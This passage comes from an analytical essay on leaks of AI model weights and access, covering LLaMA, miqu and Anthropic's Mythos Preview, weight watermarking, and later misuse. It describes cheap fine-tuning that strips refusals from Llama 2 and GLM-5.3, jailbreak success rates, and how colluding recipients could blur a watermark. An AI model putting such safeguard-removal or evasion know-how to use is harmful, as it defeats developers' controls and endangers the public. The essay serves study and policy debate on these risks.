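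The group reportedly got in through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of the company's systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in the Fortune article *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that they guessed the model's location from what they knew about where Anthropic had put earlier models. Some of that knowledge came from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with AI companies on training. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, they guessed a web address.

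None of these reports describes anyone copying the weights. A working login and the right address would have let the group use the model as a paying customer does, but not copy it. Fortune's headline called the incident a leak, but nobody published anything. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports no indication of access beyond the contractor's environment. That was an early finding by Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer and does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

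Anthropic apparently kept the weights but lost control of access to the model on the first day, sooner than Meta lost control of LLaMA. An API alone does not keep out someone with a contractor's login.

The weights reportedly leaked through a contractor, not through one of the 40 companies in the programme. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the breach "was bound to happen". He reckoned that thousands of people across those companies probably had access, and that each addition made a leak more likely. His reasoning is sound, but a count of the people who might let a model out should also include the developer's own suppliers, who may not appear on any list of approved users. Suppliers were again the weak point in October 2026, when intruders entered Anthropic through third-party business software, though the company said they had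 not reached any weights, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026).

Anthropic could still cut off access to its models. In June 2026 the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company complied by disabling both for all its customers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that this took a few hours. No government order could have done the same to LLaMA once its weights had leaked.

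### What separates the cases

| | LLaMA (2023) | miqu (2024) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had permission | Approved applicants, probably thousands | A few selected customers | About 40 organisations |
| What they received | Full copies of the weights | Compressed copies, apparently | Use of a hosted model |
| What outsiders got | The full weights | The compressed weights | Use only, as far as anyone has reported |
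| How soon | About a week | Four months at most | The same day |
| Route | A recipient, or someone close to one | A customer's employee | A contractor's access and a guessed address |
| Could the developer withdraw it? | No | No | Yes |

The number of recipients may help explain why LLaMA leaked within a week and miqu took longer. It can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's small programme leaked too, and three cases are too few to separate the effect of numbers from the other differences between them. IBTimes UK reports that Project Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 organisations by late May. It would be a much better test of whether numbers matter if outsiders could learn how many unauthorised people gained access.

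Besides being held by people outside the developer, LLaMA and miqu were most obviously alike in that hobbyists badly wanted them. Narayanan and Kapoor described the leaked LLaMA as the most capable language model available to the public, and miqu seemed to match the best that Mistral had published. Hobbyists could also run both. One user in the Hugging Face discussion claimed to be running miqu without a graphics chip, on a rented server that cost $30 a month, and getting answers to short questions in under a minute. Anyone who posted such a model could expect many people to be grateful. Some limited releases probably hold because the model is mediocre and nobody cares enough to leak it.

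A record of limited releases without leaks should therefore reassure us only if the models were worth leaking. Safely sharing ten models that few people wanted teaches a developer little about what will happen to one that many people want.

People may be less tempted to leak the largest models. A model whose weights take up a terabyte won't run on a hobbyist's computer, so fewer people would thank the leaker. Rival companies and governments could run it, but they would not need or want it to appear on 4chan. That would make a hobbyist leak less likely and a quiet sale more attractive, and we can't learn anything about quiet sales from the record of leaks.

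### Why people leak

Narayanan thought the LLaMA leaker was more likely motivated by a general attitude than by anger at Meta, a possibility Salganik had raised. In his view, many people in technology, perhaps most, feel strongly about open source and open science and think it unjust that companies hoard these models. Many are also annoyed that they can't play with the models, and he found it hard to tell which feeling was stronger. Because the leak took place on 4chan, he thought somebody might have done it for a laugh, but considered this less likely. Since thousands of people had access, he thought it very probable that at least one would want to leak the model.

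The little we know about the other cases fits. Mensch's description of an over-enthusiastic employee suggests someone who liked the technology and meant the company no harm, though Mensch also had a commercial reason to be gentle about a customer's staff. The people who got into Mythos Preview belonged to a Discord group that hunts for information about unreleased models, and they reportedly used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Landymore's *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI* relays the source's claim that they were interested in "playing around" with new models. Nobody in any of the three cases is known to have acted for money.

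This makes it harder for a developer to prevent leaks by vetting recipients. Checking that an applicant really works at a university will keep out some criminals but few enthusiasts, who are the people most likely to apply for a new research model. Refusing everyone who believes in open science would exclude a large share of the researchers the programme was for.

Enthusiasts who think the public should have a model have to publish it, which reveals the leak. Those who just want to use it are better off keeping quiet. The Mythos group used the model for two weeks before the public heard about it, and the case might never have become public if someone who knew about it hadn't talked to a journalist. The known cases therefore probably include most of the leakers who wanted to share a model and few of the people who wanted one for themselves.

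### Marking each copy

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter took its idea of tracing leaked models from film studios, which put a different hidden mark in each screener, the copy they send to a critic before a film comes out. If the film turns up online, the studio reads the mark and checks its records to see whose copy it was.

The comparison also holds in a way the newsletter did not mention. A critic who loses the studio's trust gets no more screeners, so the studio can punish a leak without going to court. A developer could likewise cut off a researcher, or the researcher's whole university department, which would give colleagues a reason to be careful. Developers could strengthen this threat by telling one another whom they had caught, but the newsletter warned that cooperation between AI companies might face antitrust objections.

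The comparison is weaker for the harm a leak does. A studio mainly needs to protect a film until it goes on sale, because after that anyone can see it. A developer that restricts a model because it is dangerous has no date after which protection matters less.

Encrypting the weights, as the newsletter also suggested, would have helped against someone who only came across Meta's download address, since that person would still have needed the key. It would not have stopped an approved recipient, who has to decrypt the weights to use them and can then copy the decrypted files.

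The newsletter's proposed mark was a Trojan, a secret behaviour that the developer trains into the model, such as giving a particular odd answer to a particular meaningless phrase. The developer would give each recipient's copy its own phrase, then identify a leaked copy by trying all the phrases until one worked. This would not require the leaked file, so the developer could also check a suspicious chatbot running on somebody else's servers. However, a Trojan changes what the model does, which is unwelcome in a model meant for scientific study, and a recipient might remove it by accident through further training. The newsletter did not explain how to make one that nobody could detect.

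### A watermark in the weights

A developer can put a forensic watermark in the weights themselves without noticeably changing the model's behaviour, because a model has billions of weights and still works if some of them are very slightly off. The developer picks a large set of weights and nudges each a tiny amount up or down, in a pattern that only it knows. No single weight looks unusual, but when the developer checks all the chosen weights against the pattern, the nudges add up while the natural variation mostly cancels out.

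Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a watermark of this kind. Two of the four researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, which had called for such marks three years earlier. They set the size of each nudge at

6*σ* / √*R*

where *R* is the number of weights chosen and *σ* is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer, a measure of how widely they are spread. With 10,000 chosen weights, each one moves by 6% of the standard deviation. If there were no mark, the average over 10,000 weights, each multiplied by plus or minus one according to the secret pattern, would typically differ from zero by about 1% of the standard deviation. With the mark it is about 6%, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Choosing more weights allows smaller nudges, because there are more of them to add up.

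Brown and colleagues used this method to hide a 128-bit message, plus 64 check bits for correcting a few errors when the message is read. They were concerned with theft, so they meant the message to record when and where a copy was made, such as the data centre or server. A developer running a gated download could instead insert a recipient's number, and 128 bits are more than enough to give every person a different one. Computing the watermark took a tenth of a second on an A100 chip, excluding the time to load the model.

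At that speed a developer could mark a thousand copies in under two minutes, for about six cents of computing at the rental price Presser quoted in 2023. Large models have larger layers, but even if the work took a thousand times as long, it would cost about $56, far less than the millions Meta spent on training LLaMA. The developer would also have to give each recipient a different file, but if it marked only one layer, the rest of the model could be the same for everyone.

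People rarely leave a leaked model unchanged, so a watermark has to survive fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues worked out how training on a sample of ordinary text would push the layer's weights, and arranged the mark so it did not lie in that direction. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million word fragments, at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 (the learning rate sets the size of each weight adjustment). Fewer than 3% of the hidden bits were wrong afterward, and the check bits corrected them all, which recovered the whole message.

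This is a promising result from a limited experiment. They marked one layer of a small model and assumed that other layers would behave similarly, and the fine-tuning was light. They say they did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the mark, and a leaker who suspects a watermark would surely try. The easiest way might be to find a second recipient. The two could subtract one copy from the other to see exactly which weights differ, then blur the mark by averaging their copies. This is a realistic worry for a programme with thousands of recipients.

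Compressing a model by rounding its weights (quantising) might also damage the mark, because it alters every weight. The watermark experiment did not test this. In the miqu discussion, one user asked whether the leaker had removed Mistral's watermark by quantising the model, and another replied that Mistral had quantised it itself. If so, Mistral could have added the mark afterwards or checked that it survived.

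### Finding the leaker and what comes after

A watermark can show the developer whose copy leaked but not who leaked it. If an intruder took the files from an approved researcher's computer, the mark would point to the researcher, and a developer that treated it as proof of guilt would punish someone who had been hacked. If the copy had gone to a company, the mark would identify only the company, and the developer would need its help to find out which employee was responsible.

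Miqu is the only known leak of a model that its developer says was watermarked. Mensch mentioned the watermark and the employee in the same sentence, but he did not say that the watermark identified the employee. The case is compatible with watermarks catching leakers but doesn't show that they do, because Mistral had only a few customers to ask and the employee may have confessed. It is also unclear whether the watermark was in the weights or in the model's behaviour.

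The Mistral leak shows that a watermark doesn't necessarily prevent a leak. A watermark can only deter people who know about it or suspect it, and Mensch did not say whether Mistral had told its customers. For a developer that wants to prevent leaks, announcing the mark therefore matters more than the mark itself. Keeping it secret makes sense only if the developer cares more about catching leakers than about preventing leaks.

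The risk of being caught could strongly deter the kind of person who seems to have leaked models so far. Suppose somebody would value a forum's gratitude as much as $500, but would lose $50,000 through a lost job and legal costs if caught. If money and gratitude were all that mattered, any chance of being caught above 1% would be enough to stop them, and a working watermark would make the chance far higher. But a watermark would do much less to stop someone who saw publishing the model as a moral duty, or who lived where the developer could not sue.

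The threat of punishment also has to be believable. The LLaMA leaker left a personal download link in the torrent, which was at least as good a clue as a watermark, but no public punishment followed. When an employee of a Mistral customer leaked one of the company's models, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, named neither the employee nor the customer. He left the copy on Hugging Face alone and suggested only that the uploader "might consider attribution". Many users discussing the leak were delighted, and several called it a publicity win for Mistral. One angry commenter argued that a games company would have sent copyright notices and perhaps sued, and that people were responding to Mistral's generosity by demanding more. Mistral's response was sensible for a company that had lost an outdated model and wanted to keep its customers and its reputation, but anyone thinking of leaking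 the next one could conclude that nothing much would happen to them.

Catching and punishing leakers does not get a model back. By the time Mensch commented, users had already made new copies in other formats, and finding the employee could not remove them. A watermark might help with later copies, since the developer could recognise its model inside a company's product and demand that the company stop using it, but the developer has no similar leverage over private individuals. A watermark can prevent the first leak only if recipients expect consequences serious enough to stop them, so it fails at prevention if even one isn't deterred.

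The developer of a hosted model can use its own records to find the account responsible for misuse and close it. Anthropic evidently did not do this quickly enough with Mythos Preview, since the group still had access when Bloomberg reported on it. Closing an account also doesn't take back what its owner has already obtained. That hardly matters if the group was making simple websites, but someone who had spent those two weeks asking Mythos Preview for flaws in other people's software would still know about those flaws.

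## What people did with LLaMA after the leak

Most people who downloaded LLaMA in the first days of March 2023 could not do much with it. Even the smallest model needed a powerful graphics card, setup took some programming skill, and the models continued text instead of answering questions. These obstacles were a reason to stay calm about the leak, but most were gone within two weeks.

### From the data centre to the laptop

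A computer uses all of a model's weights to produce each token (a word or part of one), so it needs to keep them in fast memory. At two bytes per weight, LLaMA-7B takes up 13 gigabytes and LLaMA-13B about 24, more than most home graphics cards could hold. Willison told VentureBeat that before LLaMA, many people thought running any useful language model took $16,000 worth of video cards.

On 10 March, a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a MacBook's ordinary processor. It first compresses the weights to about four bits each by dividing them into small blocks, storing a scaling factor for each block and rounding every weight to one of 16 levels. The 7B model shrank to 3.9 gigabytes and the 13B model to 7.6, with some loss of precision. Gerganov did not supply the weights. Users had to obtain them and put them in a folder,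 according to an early copy of his instructions, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*.

Willison had the 7B model running on his laptop that night and the 13B model the next morning. According to his notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, this took only a handful of commands, but his laptop was expensive. He prompted the 7B model with "The first man on the moon was", and it continued with Neil Armstrong's name, his correct age and the right date. He then asked for punning names for a coffee shop run by otters and got suggestions such as The Stag and Doe Café and The Duck and the Truck Café, which he called "all rubbish".

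Willison also tried a prompt he liked to use as a first test of AI safety, asking for a step-by-step guide to raising the dead. ChatGPT refused on ethical grounds. LLaMA did not refuse, but it produced what looked like a catalogue entry for a book on witchcraft. A person with bad intentions would have had the same trouble getting a useful answer.

Others tried smaller machines. On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran LLaMA-7B on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card, at about ten seconds per token, or around 22 minutes for a 100-word answer. The next day Anish Thite got it working on a Pixel 6 phone, where the same answer would have taken nearly an hour. By early May people were getting five tokens a second on that phone, 130 times as fast, according to a Google researcher's internal memo that the newsletter SemiAnalysis published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

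Users also found ways to run the largest model on less hardware. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, one person ran LLaMA-65B on a single A100. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory and the original weights take up about 130 gigabytes, so this user must have compressed them too.

### Teaching it to answer

The lack of chat training looked like the hardest obstacle. Presser had estimated that overcoming it could take up to two years, but a Stanford group did it ten days after the leak.

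Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, described a model that they had made from LLaMA-7B in three steps:

1. They started with 175 tasks, such as writing an email, each with an answer that a person had written.
2. They showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a few of these at a time and had it continue the list with new tasks and answers. They repeated this until they had 52,000 different ones, which cost less than $500.
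3. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the 52,000 examples for three hours on eight A100s, which cost less than $100.

The Stanford group's last step took 24 hours of computing on an A100, while Meta had used 1.77 million hours for the final training runs of all four models. Meta's training had already given LLaMA its knowledge of language, so the Stanford group mostly had to teach it to respond to questions with answers.

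Five of the group's students then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, but with so few comparisons its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 58%. The students were also judging their own model, and on single questions rather than conversations. Alpaca hallucinated more often than text-davinci-003, and gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, added that the comparison had probably used the full-sized weights, so it did not show how well a compressed copy would do on a laptop.

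Even so, a hobbyist could afford $600, and the price soon fell. Later in March Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, published Alpaca-LoRA, which repeated the training within hours on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Wang used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of corrections to them. If a layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, almost 17 million numbers, LoRA describes the correction to it as the product of two narrow grids, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,000 numbers. The computer adjusts 1/256 as many numbers, and users can share the corrections as a small separate file. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the finished model could run on a Raspberry Pi.

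More models followed within weeks. The Google researcher listed Vicuna, a 13B model that several universities trained for about $300, and Koala, which Berkeley trained for about $100. Vicuna's makers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted on a public website, so they did not need to use OpenAI's API.

These cheap models' knowledge therefore came from Meta's weights and much of their style from OpenAI's models, although OpenAI's terms prohibited people from using its output to develop competitors. OpenAI had kept its weights private, but people could still copy some of its models' behaviour. Meta's licence and OpenAI's terms were about equally hard to enforce against a graduate student or a hobbyist.

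### How much of this needed the leak

Alpaca probably did not use the leaked weights. Taori and colleagues do not explain how they obtained LLaMA, but a Stanford laboratory is the kind of applicant Meta had in mind, and they seem to have intended to follow the licence. They limited Alpaca to academic research and asked Meta for guidance before releasing the model's weights. Their public demonstration filtered harmful requests and put a statistical watermark in the output so that others could detect its text. They later closed the demonstration because of its cost and the filter's weaknesses.

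The Stanford researchers also published their recipe and data, after considering whether bad actors would use them. They decided that the benefits to research outweighed the risk, and that the method was so simple that publishing the details would add little to it. The leak on 3 March let anybody follow the recipe. If Meta had kept control of the weights, only approved applicants could have done so. A hobbyist with a private chatbot that June might have been relying on the leaked weights, Gerganov's program and Stanford's training data, the last two of which were probably lawful.

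LoRA made it even less clear what Meta's licence covered. It stores the changes from fine-tuning in a small file, separate from the original weights, and the Google researcher thought people could therefore share that file without regard to the licence. That may be right, though nobody had tested it in court. But the file is useless without LLaMA, and most hobbyists got LLaMA from the torrent.

Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, 137 days after the torrent appeared. If it would have done so without the leak, the leak gave the public a model of this kind at most about four and a half months early. The gain may have been smaller, because other developers were already training models from scratch. The chip company Cerebras released some on 28 March, and in April a company called Together began rebuilding LLaMA's training data from the description in Meta's paper. But the leak may have encouraged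 Meta to publish Llama 2, in which case the leak's effects lasted much longer.

### The Google memo

The researcher whose memo SemiAnalysis published on 4 May 2023 gave the leak far more credit, arguing that Google and OpenAI had no lasting advantage (no "moat") over volunteers, and that the volunteers' progress had begun when they got LLaMA, their "first really capable foundation model". In the researcher's view, people with little money could now improve LLaMA in days, while Google needed months to train a new giant model.

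SemiAnalysis said it had verified that the memo was genuine, but neither its writers nor the other researchers it asked agreed with the conclusions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said much the same, although he admitted he had not read it in detail.

The memo is useful evidence of how the leak looked to a well-informed competitor, but it is less reliable as a history. Its author dates Gerganov's fast MacBook version to 18 March, although Willison had been using llama.cpp a week earlier. The author also claims on thin evidence that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", while calling the test behind Vicuna's results "suspect". Koala's test was better because people judged the answers, and more than half the time they preferred Koala or had no preference. But this would also be true if they had preferred ChatGPT 49% of the time and Koala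 20%.

The memo has the same weakness as Schneier and Waldo's essay. Its author wrote that cutting-edge research had become affordable, but only fine-tuning had.

The author correctly predicted that the gap between open and closed models would stay small, but also expected open models to overtake closed ones, which has not happened. The companies that publish strong weights are mostly large and well funded. The author also named Meta as the one clear winner, because it could build this free work into its products. Meta gained a large following among developers but did not keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

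The author wrote that Google and OpenAI tightly controlled how people used their models, but that "this control is a fiction" because anyone with unsanctioned purposes could pick a freely available model. What people did with LLaMA is better evidence of how much this availability mattered for misuse.

### Hate speech

Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer in information security, connected LLaMA to a chat server on Discord within weeks of the leak. He named the bot BasedGPT, after Elon Musk's wish for a "based" alternative to ChatGPT. He told Vice, in *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot*, that it was more creative than ChatGPT because it had no rules. The server had over 350 members. One got the bot to rank ethnic groups from worst to best. Another asked whether it was acceptable to use a racial slur, and the bot explained when it might be. The bot also performed poorly,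 answering "40,579,371" when a reporter asked who had won the Second World War.

Vice reported that Ortega had used the leaked weights, but according to *Runaway LLaMA*, he said his copy was a legitimate download. If he was telling the truth, this well-known example of the leak's consequences did not depend on the leak, and would instead show that Meta had approved someone who then offered the model to hundreds of strangers without safeguards. Ortega also published his code, and most people who wanted to run their own copy would have needed the torrent. Meta told Vice only that it investigated suspected violations of the licence.

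Ortega's server had a second project, which attracted less attention. According to a later report by Vice, he asked members to find the smallest language model that could arrange a date with a human. They were to give it their dating app conversations and paste its replies back to the match. The automated romance scams that Willison feared would use nearly the same technique, but to steal. The project also matches Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about personalised conversation, although a person still had to copy each message by hand, and members were individuals looking for dates, not a criminal operation.

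Anonymous 4chan users got altered versions of LLaMA to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories. Siegel (2023) collected screenshots of this in *‘RedPilled AI’*, an analysis for a research network on extremism and technology, and dated them to within two weeks of the leak. Users also shared guides to setting up LLaMA and made characters that mocked groups they disliked, including a caricature of a young left-wing activist called "Antifa Patty". Others used the model to write violent sexual stories.

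The leak was probably necessary for the versions that used LLaMA, since Meta seems unlikely to have approved these users. But they made some of their characters with Character.AI, a commercial service whose weights had not leaked, so they could get part of what they wanted without LLaMA.

Siegel overstates what the users had achieved. LLaMA had no safety features to bypass, though some users claimed to have done so, and a base model will often continue a bigoted opening with more bigotry. Siegel says he did not know what training the users had applied, so they may have done little more than write prompts. He was also wrong to think that such models would get better at producing violent stories the more people used them, because a downloaded model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it again.

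His worry about radicalisation is reasonable, but he gives no example of anyone being radicalised by one of these bots. He also mentions that Wizard-Vicuna, an uncensored descendant of LLaMA that anyone could download, would give advice on joining the Islamic State. He does not say whether the advice was any good, or better than what a search engine would find. Kapoor and colleagues later asked researchers to make that comparison.

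### Sexual chatbots

In June 2023 the Washington Post reported that people were making sexual chatbots from LLaMA. One was Allie, a fictional 18-year-old whose conversations sometimes included graphic fantasies of rape and abuse, according to the story's opening in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Allie the chatbot lover*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the story as an incident.

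These press reports often described LLaMA as open source, as Harrison Dupré did in *People Are Using Meta's New AI to Make Graphic Sexbots*. It was not open source at the time, so Allie's creator either had Meta's approval or was using leaked weights. Leaked weights are much more likely, but the coverage does not confirm this. Whether Allie harmed anybody is also disputed. Below the headline, Harrison Dupré's article quotes someone who thought it was good to have "a safe outlet to explore".

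A more disturbing case involved Llama 2, not the leaked LLaMA. Fortune reported on Chub, a site where users wrote characters, some of them children, for text-only sexual role-play. Chub began by letting people share characters and made little money until July 2023, when it launched a chat service using Llama 2. Subscriptions started at $5 a month, and the founder claimed more than $1 million in annualised revenue.

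Chub did not need the leak, because Meta had chosen to publish Llama 2. Whether an uncensored sexual chatbot can be called a consequence of the March 2023 leak depends on which model it uses. WormGPT may not have depended on the leak either, since according to its developer it still ran on GPT-J five months later.

### The benefits, and who got them

The most durable benefit was llama.cpp, which Gerganov wrote to run LLaMA. It now runs many other developers' models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and most programs for running language models at home use it in some form. Its team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, and by May more than 109,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project. Somebody would probably have written a similar program after Llama 2, but the leak gave Gerganov an immediate audience of thousands of people who had the weights but no suitable hardware.

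Researchers also benefited, because some questions can't be answered through an API alone. Narayanan gave the example of whether language models build an internal picture of the world, in a reply to a reader below the essay AI as Normal Technology. Taori and colleagues wrote that before LLaMA, academics had no easily accessible model close to text-davinci-003. They released their data so that academics could run controlled comparisons, and planned to test Alpaca for dangerous behaviour and try to make it safer.

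Most of this research would still have been possible under Meta's original plan, because academics could apply for access. The leak mainly helped people Meta would have turned down or who would never have applied, such as hobbyists and independent programmers. *Runaway LLaMA* notes the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model freely while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's rules, as the Stanford group did by holding back Alpaca's weights while it waited for Meta. It nevertheless favoured openness, arguing that earlier open models had done much more good than harm.

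### How the predictions turned out

Several people made predictions in the spring of 2023 that are specific enough to check.

| Who | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | LLaMA would be on a torrent within six months | Right, within days |
| Presser | Somebody would fine-tune it for conversation within two years | Right, in about a week for single questions |
| Presser | Companies would release fewer models because of the leak | Wrong overall |
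| Willison | Without a looser licence, LLaMA would be a proof of concept that people soon replaced | Right about the first LLaMA |
| Google researcher | Open models would eclipse OpenAI's | Not so far |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Reports of malicious misuse might stay absent for months | Mixed |
| Ladish | A lot of personalised spam and phishing | Unresolved |

Presser told Vice that he expected fewer releases in the long term. Some companies may have held models back, but RAND's reviewers counted 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026.

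Narayanan and Kapoor's test was whether reports of malicious misuse appeared within a few months. By September 2023 the press had reported on BasedGPT, the 4chan bots, Allie and WormGPT. But they counted a use as malicious only if the user meant to harm the recipient, and the people who talked to BasedGPT and Allie had sought them out. WormGPT was a tool for crime, but it did not use LLaMA. On a strict reading, these cases therefore favour Narayanan and Kapoor.

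A strict definition of misuse, based only on the recipient, would exclude the 4chan bots, though. They produced hatred of Jews for an audience that wanted it, and the people they might eventually harm took no part in the conversation. The bots appeared within two weeks, and under a broader definition they would count as malicious misuse that probably needed the leak.

The early cases also differ from the fraud and disinformation that most commentators feared. LLaMA may have been little use for either, but at least part of the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that fraudsters have good reason to hide the tools they use. Ortega, by contrast, ran a public server, 4chan users posted their screenshots to impress one another, and Chub had to attract customers. These cases are therefore a fair sample of open use but a very poor one of secret use.

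Ladish's forecast of personalized spam is the hardest to test because he gave no quantity or date, so no amount of spam could prove him wrong. Even if spam did become more personal after March 2023, blaming the leak would require evidence that spammers used the first LLaMA and could not have done the same with another tool.

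## Does the LLaMA record carry over to more capable models?

In the first months after the leak, people used LLaMA to make offensive chatbots, but no fraud or attack is known to have involved it. People cite this when they argue that a later leak would be harmless too. Whether the argument works depends on why so little happened. Criminals may have lacked other things they needed, such as fake accounts, gullible victims or laboratory skills, which a better model would not supply. Or LLaMA may have been too weak to help with anything dangerous. In that case a stronger model would not have the same limitation, so LLaMA's record would not show whether leaking one is harmless.

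The answer probably differs by type of harm. Propagandists need readers to believe them, and a more fluent model helps only partly with that. People who want to break into computers mainly lack skill, which LLaMA could not provide but some 2026 models can. Biological weapons are the most disputed case because making them takes both knowledge, which a model may have, and hands-on skill, which it lacks.

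### Safety training in a leaked model

LLaMA had no safety training, but a commercial model that leaked today would have some, and whoever obtained its weights might be able to remove it. Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests and published their weights in July 2023. That autumn, a group mentored by Jeffrey Ladish removed the refusals from the largest one, which has 70 billion parameters, using one GPU and less than $200.

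*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) compares Meta's model with a fine-tuned version on 783 harmful requests, most of them variations that GPT-4 wrote on the researchers' own examples. Meta's version refused 618 of the requests and the fine-tuned version refused three. The fine-tuned model had apparently lost none of its ability, since its score on MMLU, an exam-style test, was 63%, compared with 62% for Meta's version.

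The group counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases, which does not measure whether the answers would have helped anyone. Some clearly would not have. Asked how an AI could kill everyone, the smallest altered model gave a ten-step plan whose second step was to develop a plan. The largest model's answer was clearer. This fits the group's main worry, which was about later models. Removing refusals from a weak model gives users access to very little, but the same cheap procedure would give them access to whatever a stronger model can do. The group concluded that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution".

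Anthropic's researchers repeated the exercise three years later on GLM-5.3, a much more capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), and published the results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). According to ITmedia's Japanese article *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, the alteration took about 2,200 hours of GPU time and cost about $4,400, which is 22 times the 2023 price but still roughly the price of a used car. Refusals on three standard sets of harmful requests fell to about 3%, 2% and 12%. The altered model did as well as before on science questions and lost a few percent on some of the hacking tests.

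Fasano and colleagues also found that attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison somewhat overstates Claude's robustness, because the 100% came from altering the weights, which nobody outside Anthropic can do to Claude. A leaked Claude would presumably be about as easy to alter. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says more generally that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well it resists clever prompts.

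Safety training is also the only safeguard that travels with the weights, since a company's monitoring and filters stay on its servers.

### The SecureBio hackathon

Gopal and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, a study from SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, describe a hackathon whose participants had an hour to find out how somebody could obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The participants pretended to be malicious and made this plain in their questions. They questioned an ordinary copy of Llama 2 70B side by side with one that the researchers had cheaply altered to remove its safeguards. The ordinary copy usually refused, while the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information they would have needed.

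The hackathon had no group that used only the internet, so it can't show whether the altered model was any better than a search engine. The paper gives reasons to doubt that it was. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that published sources contain enough to work out several routes to the virus, and that the model's invented facts wasted much of the participants' time. They thought the model could quickly guide someone through the process if that person could recognise and ignore its mistakes, but anyone who can do that already knows quite a lot of virology.

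Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio but was writing for himself, thought the paper had run two claims together. In *Public Weights?* (2023) he separated them:

- Publishing a model's weights is dangerous because other people can easily remove its safeguards.
- Without safeguards, the models of 2023 already helped people to get the information needed to cause a pandemic.

Kaufman thought the paper demonstrated the claim about safeguards pretty well, though this hardly needed a hackathon, since the researchers could have questioned the altered model themselves. Testing the claim about existing models required a comparison group without a language model, and he wanted somebody to run one. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, though a prediction market gave that only a 17% chance. He thought even this test would be imperfect, because outside a hackathon a person can take a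 class, read textbooks or pay an expert.

The paper's title asks about future models, and its argument about them is that safeguards are easy to remove and models can be expected to improve. Both points were sound. But the hackathon was a small experiment on a model that often got its facts wrong, so it could not show how much models would have to improve to become dangerous. Critics could reasonably say that it made Llama 2 look more dangerous than the evidence justified.

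### A trial with an internet-only group

Hong and colleagues published a much better experiment in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone, and counted how many completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

This study made the comparison that the hackathon lacked, and it tested what people could do at a laboratory bench rather than only what they could find out. Its results favour the sceptics, because more than nine in ten novices failed whichever help they had, which suggests that a lack of information was not their main problem.

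The percentages make the result look firmer than it is, because they correspond to only four successes among 77 people and five among 76. With so few successes, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from the models cutting the success rate by more than three quarters to nearly tripling it. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one large enough to matter.

The bigger limitation is that the trial tested models from mid-2025. A trial like this takes months to run and publish, and developers release new models in the meantime. In hacking tests, a result that was correct for one model did not hold for another announced two months later. On an Anthropic benchmark of 100 tasks in which the model must take control of a program through a flaw, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded on none, while Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, succeeded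 on six. What a novice can do in biology may change more slowly, because the novice still has to do the work by hand. Nobody has published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so we don't know.

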